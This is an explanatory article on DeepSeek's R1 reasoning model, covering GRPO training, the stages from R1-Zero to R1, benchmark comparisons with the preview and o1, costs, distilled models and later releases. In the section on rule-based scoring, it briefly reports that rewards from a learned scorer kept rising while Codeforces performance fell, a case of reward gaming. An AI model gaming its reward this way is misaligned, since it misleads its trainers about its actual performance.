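DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores a model's answers to a question relative to one another. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the supplement to DeepSeek's *Nature* paper, explains the procedure. The model writes a group of answers to one question (16 of them in one documented run), and a program scores each by a fixed rule. In mathematics, an answer earns 1 if its final result matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. The program then computes an "advantage" for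 each answer:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If the model writes four answers and only one is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. Training then changes the model's parameters to make the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

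If three of the four are correct, each correct answer gets only +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question. The useful questions are therefore those the model answers correctly only some of the time.

GRPO also limits how much training can change the model. It gives no further credit for making a good answer more likely once its probability has risen by a set ratio, and it penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself.

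The more common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs a second neural network of similar size to predict, partway through an answer, how much reward the answer will earn. This is hard to predict for a reasoning model, which may later discard what it wrote at the start. In DeepSeek's own comparison on MATH, PPO with its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO, but it nearly caught up after careful tuning. GRPO seems to help mostly by saving memory and effort.

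Scoring answers by rule limits the problems a model can practise on. DeepSeek used about 80,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic, and left out mathematical proofs because a program can't easily check them. The alternative is to score answers with a trained model, but when DeepSeek did this for helpfulness, the scores kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell.

### From R1-Zero to R1

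DeepSeek first applied this method directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base and called the result R1-Zero. V3-Base has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. During training, accuracy on the hardest level of MATH problems rose from about 55% to 90%. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wrong" became five to seven times as common in its responses. "Wait" was almost absent at first and became frequent only after 8,000 training steps.

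DeepSeek had not given R1-Zero worked examples of this kind of second-guessing. But V3-Base had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek acknowledges that this material contained plenty of written reasoning and that some of the web pages in the training data contained answers from OpenAI's models. The training data dates from July 2024 or earlier, before o1-preview was released.

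R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the model on thousands of long chains of thought. These came from R1-Zero's correct and readable answers, which human annotators and language models rewrote in a conversational first person.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
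3. It fine-tuned V3-Base again on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 were reasoning samples from the model produced in stage 2, and the rest covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions.
4. It ran reinforcement learning again, this time also rewarding helpfulness and harmlessness.

DeepSeek calls its motive for the first stage "primarily product-driven", because users find first-person reasoning more engaging, but warns that the style may lead people to trust the model more than they should. Much of the conversational style in R1's reasoning, such as "Hmm, okay, let me break this down", therefore comes from DeepSeek's editing. The preview's reasoning was also colloquial, but DeepSeek has not explained why.

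The extra stages helped most with following instructions and with open-ended requests. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model keeps to a required format, the score rose from 46.6% for R1-Zero to 83.3% for R1. Among the reasoning tests, programming gained most, with accuracy on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench doubling from 17.1% to 34.4%. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 75.8% to 71.5%. On AIME it rose only from 77.9% to 79.8%, because reinforcement learning on V3-Base had already produced nearly all of R1's ability in contest mathematics.

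### What the preview's base model may have been

DeepSeek does not appear to have identified the preview's base model. Its account of earlier experiments narrows the possibilities, though.

The earliest dated run used Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters that Alibaba released in August 2024. According to DeepSeek, the only source for the date, the run took place before OpenAI launched o1-preview on 12 September, and so within six weeks of the Alibaba model's release. DeepSeek chose a base model from before o1 so that it could not have learned from the output of reasoning models. After about 10,000 updates, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, or six to seven of the 30 questions, compared with 7.9%, or two to three questions, for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version.

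Elsewhere in the supplement, DeepSeek writes that its initial experiments, on a 7B model and a 16B model, "consistently failed to yield meaningful improvements" on AIME. The models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. This failure is hard to reconcile with the Qwen2-Math result unless the 7B model was a different one, perhaps a general model without specialised mathematical training. Weak models would also improve slowly at first under GRPO, since a model that gets every answer in a group wrong learns nothing from the question. DeepSeek's own explanation is that small models could not use long chains of thought effectively.

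Early on, DeepSeek also tried and abandoned two methods that were more elaborate. One rewarded individual steps of reasoning, but DeepSeek found it difficult to define a step and to judge whether it was correct. The other was Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations and was used in the Go program AlphaGo. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and DeepSeek could not train a good enough model to guide the search.

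Reinforcement learning did work on base models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. In the section on costs, DeepSeek says that promising experiments on a model with 30 billion parameters, run on A100 chips, gave it the confidence to scale up to R1-Zero and R1. This is probably the 32B model with its size rounded down.

*Reasoning Revealed* reported that the preview's base model was smaller than the 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V2.5. That rules out the 671B model and very probably the 230B one, which looks like a member of the V2 family with its size rounded. Of these three sizes, only 32B is left. The run on Qwen2-Math-7B also brought a gain, but its AIME score of 22.3% is far below the preview's.

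The scores fit this guess. DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning alone and called the result Qwen2.5-32B-Zero. It scored 47.0% on AIME, less than two questions behind the preview, and 91.6% on MATH, the same as the preview. It was 3.5 points behind on GPQA Diamond.

But this is only suggestive, because models of very different sizes can get similar scores if their training differs. A 7B model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored 55.5% on AIME and 92.8% on MATH, ahead of the preview on both. DeepSeek may also have built the preview on an unpublished model of its own.

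DeepSeek does not appear to have trained the preview with reinforcement learning alone. After thinking, the preview wrote out a solution, whereas R1-Zero gave only the final answer. DeepSeek had to train R1 to write solutions, and it had probably done something similar for the preview.

### How far R1 went beyond the preview

The gap between the preview and R1 is much larger than the one between the preview and o1-preview. The o1 scores in the table are OpenAI's figures for the version of 17 December 2024. DeepSeek copied them because it had trouble accessing o1's API from mainland China.

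| Test | R1-Lite-Preview | Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.5% | 47.0% | 77.9% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH (500 problems for all but possibly the preview) | 91.6% | 91.6% | 95.9% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 58.5% | 55.0% | 75.8% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,450 | – | 1,444 | 2,029 | 2,061 |

On AIME, R1 answered about eight more questions out of 30 than the preview. That is too many to put down easily to the choice of questions, and DeepSeek averaged R1's score over 64 attempts per question. R1 also scored 75% on AIME 2025, an exam held after its release, while o1 scored 80%. (The Codeforces ratings deserve less trust, since DeepSeek may have used different contests in November and January.)

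R1 also seems to have needed less text than the preview. DeepSeek cut off R1's answers at 32,768 tokens, while the preview needed more than 100,000 to reach 66.7% on AIME. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek never explained how it measured length in the November chart.

Most of the improvement probably came from moving to a larger base model, V3-Base. Qwen2.5-32B-Zero and R1-Zero were both trained with reinforcement learning without supervised examples, and R1-Zero scored 31 points higher on AIME. Their training data may have differed, so base model size may not explain the whole gap. This explanation also assumes that the preview's base model had about 32 billion parameters.

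DeepSeek built R1 on V3-Base and took its reasoning examples from R1-Zero and R1's own intermediate versions. The preview was therefore an earlier product of the same research programme, not a model that DeepSeek trained further to make R1. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, five weeks after the preview and 25 days before R1. That left enough time for the training, since R1-Zero took 198 hours and R1 about 80, less than 12 days in all, and DeepSeek presumably had V3-Base before the public did.

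### The $294,000 figure and the 50,000 chips

DeepSeek says R1 took 147,000 GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which would cost $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. R1-Zero accounts for 101,000 of those hours, R1 itself for 41,000, and the supervised examples for 5,000.

The total covers only the final step. It excludes the earlier cost of training V3-Base, the model R1 was built on. It also excludes salaries and the experiments on smaller models, which presumably include the preview.

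On the preview's launch day, a commenter in the forum thread wrote that someone at SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, had claimed DeepSeek had more than 50,000 H100s. The H100 was one of Nvidia's most advanced chips at the time. Nobody in the thread confirmed the claim, and 50,000 is five times the number of A100s that TechCrunch reported for High-Flyer's latest cluster.

Even if DeepSeek has 50,000 H100s, as claimed, that would not contradict its cost figure. DeepSeek trained R1 on 512 chips, about 1% of that number, and the figure covers only the hours that training took. The size of DeepSeek's stock matters more for costs that the figure omits, such as failed experiments. A company with 50,000 H100s could run many of those for each one that worked.

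Someone in the same thread guessed that DeepSeek had found a cheap way to run the preview. R1's prices give that guess some support. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, and OpenAI charged $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. Prices also reflect profits or subsidies, so the difference in running costs may be much smaller.

### What DeepSeek released in January

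On 20 January 2025, two months after the preview, DeepSeek published a paper on R1, opened an API and released the weights under the MIT licence, which allowed commercial use. DeepSeek also explicitly permitted people to train other models on R1's outputs. The DeepSeek-R1 model card lists R1, R1-Zero and six distilled models, but not the preview.

DeepSeek's English announcement mentioned only "open-source models", which left it unclear what the company had promised to release. The Decoder took the phrase to mean R1, and on that reading DeepSeek fully kept its promise. Commenters in the forum thread had expected the weights of the preview itself, but got a different model.

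DeepSeek made the six distilled models by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models (Llama is Meta's open-weight family) on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage. It did not use reinforcement learning on the distilled models.

| Distilled model | AIME 2024 | MATH (500 problems) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Llama 8B | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% |
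| Qwen 14B | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Llama 70B | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% |

The 14B model, which is small enough to run on a well-equipped home computer, beat the preview on all three tests. A strong teacher made a large difference to the 32B model. It scored 72.6% on AIME, while the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, reached only 47.0% through reinforcement learning. A closely related model that Min and colleagues trained on text from the preview and QwQ had reached 46.7%. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the better and cheaper way to improve small models, but that surpassing human intelligence may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

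Some specialists had expected a smaller release. Zhang (2025), in *From Zero to Reasoning Hero*, wrote on the day R1 came out that enthusiasts and experts had "eagerly awaited" an open-source R1-Lite. The November coverage had suggested that an open R1 was coming, but none of the launch reports could give a date. The preview's scores also gave little reason to expect a model level with the full o1 within two months. By 24 January, R1 was tied for first place with o1 and a Google model in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers.

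### From a separate model to a setting

In May 2025, DeepSeek released R1-0528, the last update to R1. *Next-Level DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes its performance as approaching that of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In August 2025 DeepSeek added reasoning to its general model with V3.1, which it presented as "one model, two modes", with thinking switched on or off. The button that had sent users to a separate model in November 2024 now switched modes within V3.1. The Decoder's *Deepseek's first hybrid model V3.1 outperforms its R1 reasoning model on benchmarks* explains that a special token in the prompt switches the mode. In the model card, DeepSeek said the thinking mode gave answers comparable to R1-0528's, and faster. DeepSeek built both V3.1 and R1 from the V3 base model, so it did not need a new base to add reasoning to its general model.

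In December 2025, DeepSeek called its next major release, V3.2, "reasoning-first" (DeepSeek, 2025). The release list in its documentation, which runs to November 2026, has no R-series model after R1-0528.

The name disappeared from the API as well. When DeepSeek (2026) announced a preview of V4 in April, it gave both versions a thinking and a non-thinking mode, and set 24 July as the date for retiring "deepseek-reasoner", the API name for its reasoning service. V4 also gives users some control over how much it reasons, which the 2024 preview did not. DeepSeek's model card describes two levels of thinking, high and max, and *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* (2026) reports an additional low setting in the version of the smaller V4-Flash released that summer.

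In November 2024 DeepSeek promoted its chart with the words "Longer Reasoning, Better Performance". By October 2026 it was advertising V4.1-Flash-1017 as scoring better than the previous version with shorter outputs, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026).
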